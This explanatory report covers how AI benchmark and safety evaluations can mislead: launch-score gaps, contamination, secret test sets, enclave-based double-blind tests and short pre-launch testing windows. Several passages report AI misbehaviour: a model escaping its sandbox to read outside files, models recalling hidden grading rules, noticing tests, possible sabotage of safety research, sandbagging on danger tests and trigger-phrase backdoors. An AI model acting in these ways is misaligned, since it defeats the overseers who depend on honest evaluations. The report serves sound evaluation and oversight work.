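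The high-effort run shows why a tester must not simply drop failed requests. The model answered 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right, close to the preview's best score. But easier tasks came back sooner, and the missing tasks tended to be ones that models with less compute failed. Depending on how the model would have done on the other 63, its score on all 100 could be anywhere from 30% to 93%. ARC Prize published the partial figures with a warning and kept them off its leaderboard.

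OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. It could interpret images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. It also had less computing power available for each answer. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, but had not directly trained the released model on the benchmark. ARC Prize never tested a preview without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the drop in score came from the missing training and how much from the reduced computing power. ARC Prize also could not repeat the larger December run under its normal rules, which cap spending at $10,000 per run. It later estimated the retail cost of that run at $456,000.

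### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In the same December announcement, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that o3 could get "over 25%" on FrontierMath with aggressive computing settings, while every other model on offer scored below 2%. On April 18, 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*), Epoch AI published its own test of the released o3, which scored around 10% (BusinessGhana, *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*).

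Epoch AI gives the size of the two question sets as 180 problems for OpenAI's test and 290 for its own. For two proportions p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ questions, the standard error of the difference is:

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) = √(0.25 × 0.75/180 + 0.10 × 0.90/290) = 0.037

The gap of 15 points is therefore about four standard errors. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 to 22 points. Rounding in Epoch's figure does not change the result, since a score of 12% would still leave a gap of 3.5 standard errors. Selective reporting could not account for the gap either, because running the test ten times and publishing the best result would have added about 5 points at most on average.

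The remaining possible explanations for the gap are the choice of questions, the settings and the version of the model. A simple count suggests that the questions alone cannot explain it. A score of 10% on 290 problems means about 29 correct answers. Suppose OpenAI's 180 problems all remained in Epoch's later set, which contained those 290 problems and ten public ones that Epoch did not count. In the extreme case where the 180 included all 29 solved problems and all ten public ones, and o3 could solve those ten too, it would have scored 39 out of 180, or 22%, which is still below 25%.

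Test settings are a more likely cause. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's later result, so the preview, run at less aggressive settings, had apparently done about as well as the released model. Epoch, which had no part in OpenAI's test, suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold or more computing power. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had optimized the released version for speed and real-world use, which might cause differences on benchmarks. An outsider could separate these causes only by running both models under the same settings, but OpenAI never released the preview.

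*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) treats both Llama 4 and o3's FrontierMath score as examples of benchmark gaming. The evidence of a misleading score is stronger against Meta, given LeCun's admission. OpenAI published the lower result alongside the higher one, and Chen mentioned the aggressive settings when he announced the higher one. Branford and Kraft's main complaint about o3 is instead that OpenAI had access to most of the benchmark's questions and answers, which Epoch AI confirms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

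### When the model changes after launch

A released model may match its launch score in the first week but not in the third month. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds and automatically withdraw the finding when those conditions change. They also want automated monitoring of how a model behaves through its paid interface.

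Companies sometimes make silent updates, altering a model, its standing instructions or its filters without changing the model's name. A dated snapshot should protect against changes to the weights, but the instructions and filters may still change.

A host can also save money by serving a compressed copy. The usual method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits, which takes less memory but can make answers worse. Meta advertises that Llama 4 Scout fits on a single Nvidia H100 chip when compressed to 4 bits per weight. Its 109 billion weights take about 55 gigabytes in that form, compared with 218 at the common 16 bits. A host without enough chips at busy hours could switch to such a copy or limit the model's reasoning, and customers would still see the same model name.

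The most direct way to detect a decline is to run the same questions on a schedule, at different times of day. Small declines take many answers to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% correct to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 290 independent answers from each period. Detecting a drop to 75% takes about 1,100, and a drop to 78% about 6,500. Comparing results question by question reduces these numbers.

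Checking for any change in behavior is often cheaper than repeating the full test. The tester sends one short prompt hundreds of times and records how often each answer comes back. If a model picks "heads" in 70% of 500 replies one week and in 60% of 500 the next, the difference is 3.3 standard errors. A tester with grey-box access to next-word probabilities needs far fewer requests, because small shifts are directly visible in the probabilities. For a model with published weights, the tester can run an uncompressed copy on trusted hardware and compare its answers with the host's. These methods can detect a change but not whether the model has become worse, so a tester who finds one should run a full re-test.

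Frequent monitoring produces false alarms. A daily test at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a month, even if nothing has changed. Lowering the threshold to 0.1% reduces that chance to 3%. The tester should repeat any positive test with fresh requests before accusing a company of changing its model.

Once a company retires a snapshot, outsiders can no longer re-test it unless the weights are public. They can prepare by running the old and new versions on the same questions while both are available, and by saving every answer. ARC Prize released the prompts and answers from its larger o3 preview test, so researchers can study that model's output even though they could never use it. Leaderboards also drop old models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Chatbot Arena had silently removed 205 of its 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

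### Independent scores before general availability

Some outside scores appear before most people can use the model. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index while only selected users had access. LMArena used to list a model once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing, so pre-launch votes could make up much of the model's first public rating.

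Outside testing before release protects readers from a developer's lenient grading, and secret questions make the test harder to train for, but neither guarantees that the company will sell the model that was tested. ARC Prize's December 2024 test of o3 was independent, and nobody has disputed its scores, but they were far higher than customers could get from the model available in April 2025. Arena requires the tested and released models to be identical, but the public has to trust the developer on this until someone repeats the test after release.

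When ARC Prize tests a model before its public release, it now publishes the results no later than 30 days after that release, and sponsors cannot delay publication. If it leaves out an effort level, it promises to explain why. It runs each test only once, so readers cannot estimate from its scores how much a model's results vary between runs.

ARC Prize's newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, has models play unfamiliar games. ARC Prize may test a model with two harnesses and report the results separately. The standard harness is a minimal interface that lets the model carry forward its own notes. The other uses features designed by the model's developer, which can preserve hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. Forlini reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 63% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other. OpenAI's launch post gave 99.99%, so the outside test supported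 the announced figure, but the score depended heavily on the harness. The 63% is more relevant to a company that plans to connect Astra to its own simple software.

Other launch scores are harder to check. In November 2026 Anthropic published its own figures for Claude Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. An outsider repeating that test would need the same projects, the same agent software, and judges who apply the same standard. Stricter judges could lower the score even if the model had not changed, so the re-tester should first have the original and new judges grade the same sample of work.

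## Choosing test questions: how their dates and secrecy limit leakage into training

If a model's training data contained the test questions or their answers, which researchers call contamination, the model may recall answers it could not have worked out. This can inflate its score at launch and again in a re-test, no matter who runs the test. Testers limit contamination by using questions written after the model's training data ended, or by keeping their questions secret.

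### The order of three dates

Contamination depends on when a question became public, when the model's training data ended (its cutoff), and when the tester ran the test. If a contest publishes a problem on March 1, a model with a January cutoff cannot have trained on it, but a successor with a June cutoff may have trained on the problem and on solutions contestants posted online. Comparing the two models on this problem may therefore make the successor look more capable than it is.

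The date of the test matters if the model can search the web, because it can look up anything published before that day. It also matters if the model runs on the developer's servers, because the tester has to send the questions there. The developer could then train a later model on them, even if nobody publishes them.

*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) warns that a benchmark that no model has seen when it is created may be partly contaminated a few months later. The study used questions about companies' annual reports, and their creator kept both the questions and the answers off the web until publication. That delay prevents leakage only into models that finished training before publication.

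Cutoffs are also approximate, because developers usually give only a month and later rounds of training may add newer material. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) therefore counts a question as clean only if its answer became known at least 30 days after the cutoff.

### How much a leak adds to a score

Let s be the share of questions a model can truly solve, f the share that leaked, and m its score on the leaked questions. If the leaked questions are as hard as the rest, then:

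measured score = s + f(m − s)

Leaked test questions raise weak models' scores more than strong models' scores, which makes the models look closer in ability. If a fifth of the questions leak and models answer 95% of those correctly, a model that would otherwise score 50% scores 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.45, or 59%. The same leak would lift a model from 20% to 35%, but from 90% to only 91%.

Splitting the questions by date reveals the leak. Suppose the benchmark has 1,000 questions, half from before the model's training cutoff and half from after it. All 200 leaked questions must be among the 500 old ones. The model gets 190 of those 200 right and 150 of the other 300 old ones, so it scores 68% on old questions. On new questions it scores 50%, which is its true ability. The 18-point gap is about six standard errors. With only 50 questions in each half, the same gap would be less than two standard errors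 and could be due to chance.

How well a model recalls a leaked question depends partly on how often the question appeared in training. Zhang and Stadie reanalyzed the Hubble experiment, in which researchers inserted test material into one model's training data and trained a matching model without it. One copy of a document raised accuracy by about 1 point, 16 copies by about 21, and 256 copies by about 40.

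### Benchmarks built on dates

LiveCodeBench collects programming problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records each contest's date. In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) scored each model on problems from different periods and recommended counting only those newer than the model's training cutoff. They used the model's release date if its developer published no cutoff.

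Some models did much worse on the newer problems. Codestral, a programming model, solved 36.5% of problems from May 2023 to January 2024 but 28.3% of those from February 2024 on. A DeepSeek model released around September 2023 solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from that May but about 0% of those from September. LeetCode supplied only about 20 problems a month, so results for single months are noisy, but a fall that large is hard to explain by chance.

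Harder contests could also lower scores, but they should affect every model. Jain and colleagues found no drastic change for GPT-4 Turbo or the Claude 3 models over the same months. The drops also occurred mainly on LeetCode, while scores on AtCoder stayed fairly stable. Both findings suggest that the affected models had been trained on LeetCode problems.

Zhang and Stadie later ran a stricter test on LiveCodeBench's published results, checking whether each model's advantage over comparison models fell suddenly at its cutoff. GPT-4o's advantage fell by 9 points at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model showed a statistically significant fall at the other dates tested.

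A benchmark that uses problem dates to limit leakage needs a constant supply of new problems. When Jain and colleagues excluded everything from before September 2023, only 349 of their 511 problems remained. The sixth edition of LiveCodeBench has 1,055 problems, but the latest is from April 2025, according to *USA* (2026), a study of training methods for AI agents. If a model's training data runs to the end of 2025, every problem in that edition could be in it.

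*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics competition problems as soon as the problems appear. It covers more than 50 models and 162 problems from seven competitions. Its leaderboard marks any model released after a competition's problems appeared, since that model may have been trained on them. The researchers found strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024, an American school competition that AI developers often quote. Models often scored 10 to 20% higher on it than their results on the 2025 competition would suggest.

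Each AIME set in MathArena has only 30 problems, so score differences between years are uncertain. MathArena asks each model for four answers per problem and calculates its margin of error as if all 120 answers were independent. At a score of 80%, this gives a standard error of 3.7 points. But a model that fails a problem once will often fail it again, so the standard error of each year's score could be as high as 7.3 points when comparing years.

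Competition problems have also become too easy for the best models. Vals AI stopped adding models to its *AIME* ranking after the leader reached 98% in April 2026. At that level, contamination can hardly raise a score, so a date split can no longer reveal it. MathArena has moved on to questions from recent research papers. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), it changed its method in August to favor conjectures and previously open questions that new papers had just settled.

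### What the 2026 results show

Recent studies that split test questions by date disagree. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested models on forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. Every model with enough questions settled before its training cutoff to allow a comparison was 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on those than on later ones. The models' ranking on all 208 questions had a correlation of only 0.53 with their ranking on 94 clean ones.

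*ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, found the opposite. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.5% on questions based on sources newer than its training cutoff and 59.6% on older ones. GPT-5.4 showed a similar difference, but based on only three newer questions. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks AI agents to rediscover published scientific findings, found no consistent advantage on older tasks after separating tasks by difficulty.

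Zhang and Stadie explain how a model can score higher on earlier questions without any leak. They tested five leading models on forecasting questions settled after each model's training cutoff, so no model could have trained on the outcomes. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions than on the later half, which an auditor would normally read as contamination. The likely reason is that a model's general knowledge is most useful for events soon after its cutoff and less useful for later ones. They proved that a tester cannot distinguish this effect from a leak using scores alone, however many questions the test includes.

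A tester can separate the effect of contamination from that of harder questions or staler knowledge by using a comparison model that hasn't been trained on any of the questions. Suppose the suspect model scores 68% on old questions and 50% on new ones, while the comparison model falls from 45% to 40%. That 5-point fall suggests that harder questions or staler knowledge account for 5 of the suspect model's 18 points, leaving 13 for contamination. This works only if those other factors would lower both models' scores by the same amount. A very weak comparison model may fail nearly all the questions, old and new, and the tester would then attribute the suspect model's whole drop to contamination.

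Using a well-matched comparison model, Zhang and Stadie found no significant contamination in five models whose raw scores had suggested it, although their test could have missed small effects. The gaps in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* may therefore be partly or even mostly due to something other than contamination. However, a separate test did find a sudden drop for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff.

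*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for contamination without using dates. It tested four base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, word for word, with the correct answers. One recitation reproduced a misspelling, "examble", from the original.

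Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K. Marking every recited question wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among the four models.

This adjustment is deliberately harsh because it gives no credit for questions the model can recite, even though the model may also be able to solve them. It cut ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91% to 17%, but only 20% of the questions could still earn credit, so ERNIE must have solved about 86% of those. If those questions were typical of the whole test and absent from its training data, the leak added about 5 points to its score, rather than the 74 that the adjustment removed. The leak could have added more if ERNIE had also trained on some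 questions that it didn't recite exactly.

The same study found signs of leakage in later training. One task was to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its answer included the exact vocal ranges that the grading program checked, which weren't in the instructions. When it solved tasks normally, its output included such hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

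### New dates on old problems

A newly published problem may be a near-copy of an old one. MathArena relies on competition organizers to check that their problems are original. Benchmarks built by rewriting old questions lack this protection, and Balunovic and colleagues argue that models can still benefit from having seen the underlying reasoning. Reworded copies also make it harder for developers to remove test questions from their training data, because filters that match text will miss them.

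Rewriting questions can also hide the evidence of a leak. *Test of Time* (2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o4-mini reworded 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had scored lower on problems published after their training cutoffs, but this drop disappeared with the new wording. The rewording may have removed some of the benefit of memorization, or only made it harder to detect. Similar scores before and after a cutoff therefore do not prove that a benchmark's questions stayed out of the training data.

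Date splits don't work when a model can search the web, because it can look up material published after its training cutoff. Testers can turn search off, but then they aren't testing the product that many customers use. They can also leave it on and ask about events that haven't happened yet, though they can't score the answers until the outcomes are known.

### Secret questions on a developer's servers

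Keeping a question secret can keep it useful after its date no longer rules out leakage into training data. If a model's weights are public, evaluators can run it on their own computers without showing the questions to anyone. But the developer of a hosted model receives every question as readable text. Before release, outside evaluators normally have to use a hosted model, because developers rarely hand over the weights.

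Before launch, the developer may still be training the model, so test questions sent to an early checkpoint could raise the score of the version it releases. After launch, questions sent to a fixed snapshot can help only later versions. The developer doesn't need the answer key, since its staff or another model can write the answers. Questions can also leak by accident if a company stores the prompts it receives and later trains on them.

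Secrecy also protects tests of dangerous abilities, where developers want low scores. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer that knows the tasks could train its model to underperform on them, or to behave safely only during those tests.

### The FrontierMath dispute

FrontierMath was meant to prevent contamination by using new, unpublished mathematics problems, but OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal, and that OpenAI and Epoch AI agreed to keep their partnership secret until the launch of o3. The public therefore learned who had funded the benchmark only around the time OpenAI used it to promote a model.

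OpenAI had most of the questions and solutions, but Epoch AI later described a held-out set of about 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. Comparing a model's scores on the two sets can reveal memorized solutions, but only if they raise the score a lot. Suppose a model scores about 25% on 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has. The difference between that score and its score on the 50 held-out problems has a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points, so a gap of less than about 13 points could easily be due to chance. OpenAI could also work out its own solutions to the held-out problems.

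Branford and Kraft go further than the evidence when they write that this kind of deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation." No one has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, and the released o3's score of about 10% in Epoch AI's own test is evidence against large-scale memorization. If o3 had memorized a fifth of those problems and answered 95% of them correctly, those answers alone would have given it a score of 19%. But the score doesn't rule out subtler uses, such as choosing between training methods by their FrontierMath results, and it is weak evidence about the more powerful preview version. Because of the secrecy and the verbal agreement, outsiders had no good way to check.

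### Held-out sets and promises

Evaluators can publish some of their test questions as examples and keep most of them secret as a held-out test set. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, built 100 computer games to test AI models, released 10% of them and kept the rest private. The released games are about as hard as the full set, so a model that does much better on them may have been trained on them. But with only ten released games, this comparison can reveal only a large difference. The researchers also tested hosted models such as GPT-5.2 on the full set, which sent images from the private games to the model developers' servers.

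Balunovic and colleagues object that outsiders can't check results on private questions, and that the owners may give some companies better access than others. Private sets are also expensive to make. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions in many subjects, needed a prize fund of $500,000 to attract contributors.

Evaluators who must use a developer's servers usually rely on a contract or on "zero-logging", a promise not to store their prompts. Both are cheap and work with any model, but an evaluator can't easily confirm that the developer deleted everything. A cautious evaluator therefore treats a question as used up for that developer once they have sent it. An evaluator with 600 secret questions who needs 200 for each test can then run three tests before writing more.

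### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test in which neither side had to reveal its secrets to the other. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) described it as the first such evaluation of a proprietary model near the frontier. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model already available to the public, so it tried out the method but did not test an unreleased model.

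The method depends on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer. The computer's chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the computer's owner should be unable to read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running with a secret key it holds. Anyone who knows the correct fingerprint can check that nobody has swapped the software.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it, while the evaluator prepares the questions and any grading code. One of them rents the enclave from a cloud company and can switch it off, but has no other privilege. Each then requests the enclave's signed fingerprint and checks it. If their programs need to work closely together, they can first exchange dummy versions of the model and questions.

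Both sides then upload their real material through encrypted connections. Each reviews the other's code, parts of which may be hidden to protect trade secrets. Software checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The test runs only after both sides approve it, and the enclave sends the results to the recipients both sides chose beforehand.

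AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, ran the first test with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another test with its own prompts about content harmful in Singapore. The nonprofit OpenMined wrote the coordinating software. Its account, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, confirms that Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses.

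| Material | Google | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Visible | Hidden |
| Test prompts | Hidden | Visible |
| Model's responses | Hidden | Visible |
| Code that runs the model | Visible | Only partly open to inspection |
| Signed fingerprint of the enclave's software | Can check it | Can check it, through a Google service |

The evaluators still had to trust Google in several ways. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't work together against them. Here the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model. Google's services signed and verified the report containing the fingerprint, and outsiders could not fully rebuild the operating system to confirm that it matched the published source code. Some of Google's code for running Gemini was proprietary, and removing it would have taken too much engineering work. The evaluators therefore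 could not rule out that some of the code handling their prompts could leak them. Trask and colleagues, who all work for organizations that took part in the pilot, disclose these gaps and write that AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted it.

Even with these gaps, the pilot offered better protection than a promise not to store prompts. A leak would have required a false fingerprint or hidden code that evaded the enclave's restrictions, whereas an ordinary hosted test can leak through a routine log file.

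Enclaves slow the chips by less than 5%, so computing power is not the main obstacle to using the method more widely. An earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK institute used only the old GPT-2 model and five rows of biology data, all of it public. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the trial took 28 minutes. Moving the data and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The Gemini pilot also needed legal agreements and code reviews. It used a single Nvidia H100 chip, whereas the largest models need many chips working together, and nobody has yet shown the method on that scale.

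Hiding the questions also doesn't prevent selective reporting if the developer sees a score for every variant it submits. If ten equally good variants can each solve half of such questions, the best score among them on a set of 100 would be about 58% on average, 8 points too high. Evaluators can prevent this by withholding every score until the developer has chosen the version it will release.

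## Outside safety testing before launch: how much time and access evaluators get

Keeping test questions secret stops a developer from training a model to do well, or deliberately badly, on a particular test. But evaluators can still miss a dangerous ability if they have too little time or too little access to the model, and the developer controls both before release. Most of the access periods published since 2024 lasted between three working days and three weeks, while two sets of guidelines recommend at least 20 business days, or four weeks.

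### The steps of a danger test

The developer and the evaluator first agree on which dangers the test will cover. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch on September 1, it looked only at how well the model could do AI research and development. It did not check whether Anthropic had kept to the risk thresholds in its policies. A narrow scope makes the work feasible, but a reassuring result applies only to the dangers the evaluator looked for.

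Next, the developer provides a checkpoint, usually through a paid interface like the one customers use. It may add or replace checkpoints during the test. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a post by the blogger miclchen, collects the access times that developers and evaluators had published. An AI model did the research, and miclchen spot-checked it. In 2024, METR received OpenAI's o1-mini on August 28 and o1-preview on September 3, and finished testing both on September 9. OpenAI launched them three days later.

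The evaluator then builds and debugs the tests. This often means giving the model a simulated computer with tools and writing a program to score what it does. Tests that worked on the previous model may be too easy for the new one. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tested, and METR could not establish a limit without developing more hard tasks. The simulated computer also has to contain the model. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, the model used a flaw in its closed-off environment, or sandbox, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

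Once the tests run reliably, the evaluator tries to elicit the model's full ability, then investigates each task the model failed. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have refused, misread the instructions or run into a broken tool. The evaluator also needs to check high scores. Mythos 5.1 did very well in a contest to train a small language model quickly, and METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models for such tasks.

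Finally, the evaluator reports its findings to the developer, ideally while there is still time to act on them, and submits any public version of the report to the developer for review. METR delivered preliminary results on GPT-5 on August 1, 2025, six days before the launch.

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build software suited to the model or repeat failed runs. They rely instead on public benchmarks and basic prompting, which tend to find only obvious problems. Most of these shortcuts make the model look less capable than it is, which favors the developer when the test is for danger. More time can also correct tests that exaggerate a danger.

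### How long evaluators have had

In the table below, the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), the figure for Mythos 5.1 from METR, and the rest from the statements that miclchen collected.

| Model and launch date | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
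| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days, on two checkpoints |
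| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

The two figures for o3 may describe the same period, since three working weeks contain 15 working days. Other entries are harder to compare because evaluators may not spend all of their access time testing. For example, the American government institute had a one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5, which included at least two or three days of adversarial testing.

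Companies that publish these figures may also be more generous to evaluators than those that don't. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked developers for the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before release. OpenAI reported more than two weeks. The Chinese company Zhipu AI reported more than three, but outsiders can't confirm this because Zhipu wrote that it intended to share its model with evaluators it preferred not to name. xAI had commissioned no independent tests of its model before release.

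An evaluator can make up for limited time with information from the company, as METR did with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a member of the team that tracks AI research ability. METR relied mainly on this material and its knowledge of earlier models, and used its own tests as a supplement. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The extra information made this judgement better informed, but also more dependent on the accuracy of Anthropic's answers.

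When evaluators get access matters as well as how long they have it. METR (2026) recorded its observations on an early version of the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on September 23. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared 47 days later, on November 9. The gap gave the company time to respond to the findings, but the model could also have changed before release.

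A developer can also refuse access altogether. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times, Anthropic declined to give the UK institute Mythos 5.1 before release, although it gave similar American organizations access. The institute had tested every earlier Anthropic model since its access began, and its findings had led to changes in the company's defenses. It could still find flaws in Mythos 5.1 later, but, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, too late for Anthropic to fix them before launch.

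### Why Apollo Research gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research tests whether AI models secretly pursue goals that their users or developers did not give them. It received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and another on January 26. Anthropic launched the model on February 5.

Apollo's preliminary tests found no serious misbehavior, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test, so its good behavior was weak evidence of how it would act elsewhere. Apollo believed that learning much more would require substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It decided to give no formal assessment. In their joint summary, Apollo and Anthropic warn readers not to treat the work as evidence for or against the model's alignment, meaning whether its aims match what its developer intended.

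The UK institute used its three working days to study a narrower question, whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if Anthropic used it internally. It found no sabotage. It also measured how often the model refused to help with such research, because testers have little chance to see whether a model would sabotage a task it refuses to do. Opus 4.6 refused in 26% of interactions, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5.

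The institute cautioned that it had tried a limited number of scenarios and tested no other route to harm, and that the model might still sabotage research very rarely or when it was confident that nobody would notice. Of the two outside evaluators of Opus 4.6, one reported a narrow finding with these limitations and the other declined to reach any conclusion, so it would be wrong to say that two organizations had cleared the model.

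### The 20-day standard and three levels of access

The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most testing methods and serious risks. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, states that evaluators often need at least 20 business days for "substantially novel systems". AEF-1 therefore leaves more room for shorter tests of small updates to familiar models.

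METR had about a quarter of the recommended time to test GPT-4.5, half for Mythos 5.1 and three quarters for o3. GPT-5 came closest to the recommendation. METR received the model's first checkpoint 20 weekdays before launch, but delivered its preliminary results on the 17th of those days. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no leading company appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days.

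They proposed three levels of access, which combine time with what evaluators can do to the model and what they know about it:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: black-box | Outputs, written reasoning, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, filters on or off | Topics in the training data, standing instructions, safeguards and how well they work | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
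| 2: grey-box | Also fine-tuning, next-word probabilities and the filters' responses | Also run settings and detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | Large gains in ability |
| 3: white-box | Also the model's internal signals, custom training methods and direct testing of the filters | Also a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Exceptional gains in ability, especially if the release decision depends on the results |

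Charnock and colleagues match these levels to three terms in the EU code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. This is their interpretation, because the code does not specify what access each term requires. They think leading companies could provide the second level today. When they wrote, no outside evaluator had tried white-box testing on a closed model.

Deeper access can save some time. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer with a probability of 0.1%. A tester who sees only outputs needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester who can read the model's next-word probabilities may find it with a single request. This helps less with long answers and multi-step tasks, because the model can reach a dangerous result in too many ways.

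But neither deeper access nor more time fully replaces the other. Evaluators need time to fine-tune a model or study its internal signals, and to read the documents a company shares. And if a model misbehaves only when it sees a secret trigger phrase, evaluators who can only send it prompts may never find the phrase, even with more time.

### Arguments for shorter windows

Longer tests mean more work for the developer's staff, who have to supervise the evaluators, answer questions and keep the test version running, often while preparing the launch. Waiting for the results may also delay the release. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change so much during a 20-day test that the evaluators study something quite different from what the public gets.

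Security is another concern. Hurel and colleagues list seven risks of giving outsiders access to closed models, including theft of the model, stolen login details and access that continues after it should have ended. Developers can reduce these risks by giving each evaluator only the access the test requires and accounts that expire automatically, but this also takes staff time.

These objections are strongest if all the testing has to happen between the final model's completion and its launch. The evaluator could instead spend 16 days building and running tests on an early checkpoint, then four days repeating the most important ones on the version the company intends to release. The earlier findings probably still apply if the results match, and any differences show the company which tests need more time. For Opus 4.6, the UK institute tested an early checkpoint and later confirmed that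 its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model.

Testing several checkpoints can also reveal more than testing one. Anthropic tested multiple checkpoints of Opus 4.6, with and without safety training, and found that some were stronger on chemical and biological tasks while others were stronger on hacking or autonomous work. It included the scores from every checkpoint in its assessment, and for many danger tests it reported the highest score. Reporting the best of many scores is cautious in a danger test, although it inflates a model's result on a leaderboard.

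Standard contracts and a dedicated contact at the company would also save days that evaluators now spend negotiating. Starting earlier and preparing better is therefore a better response to the drawbacks of long tests than accepting a three-day test of an unfamiliar model.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 300 tasks and it never does anything dangerous. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If the model fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

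(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

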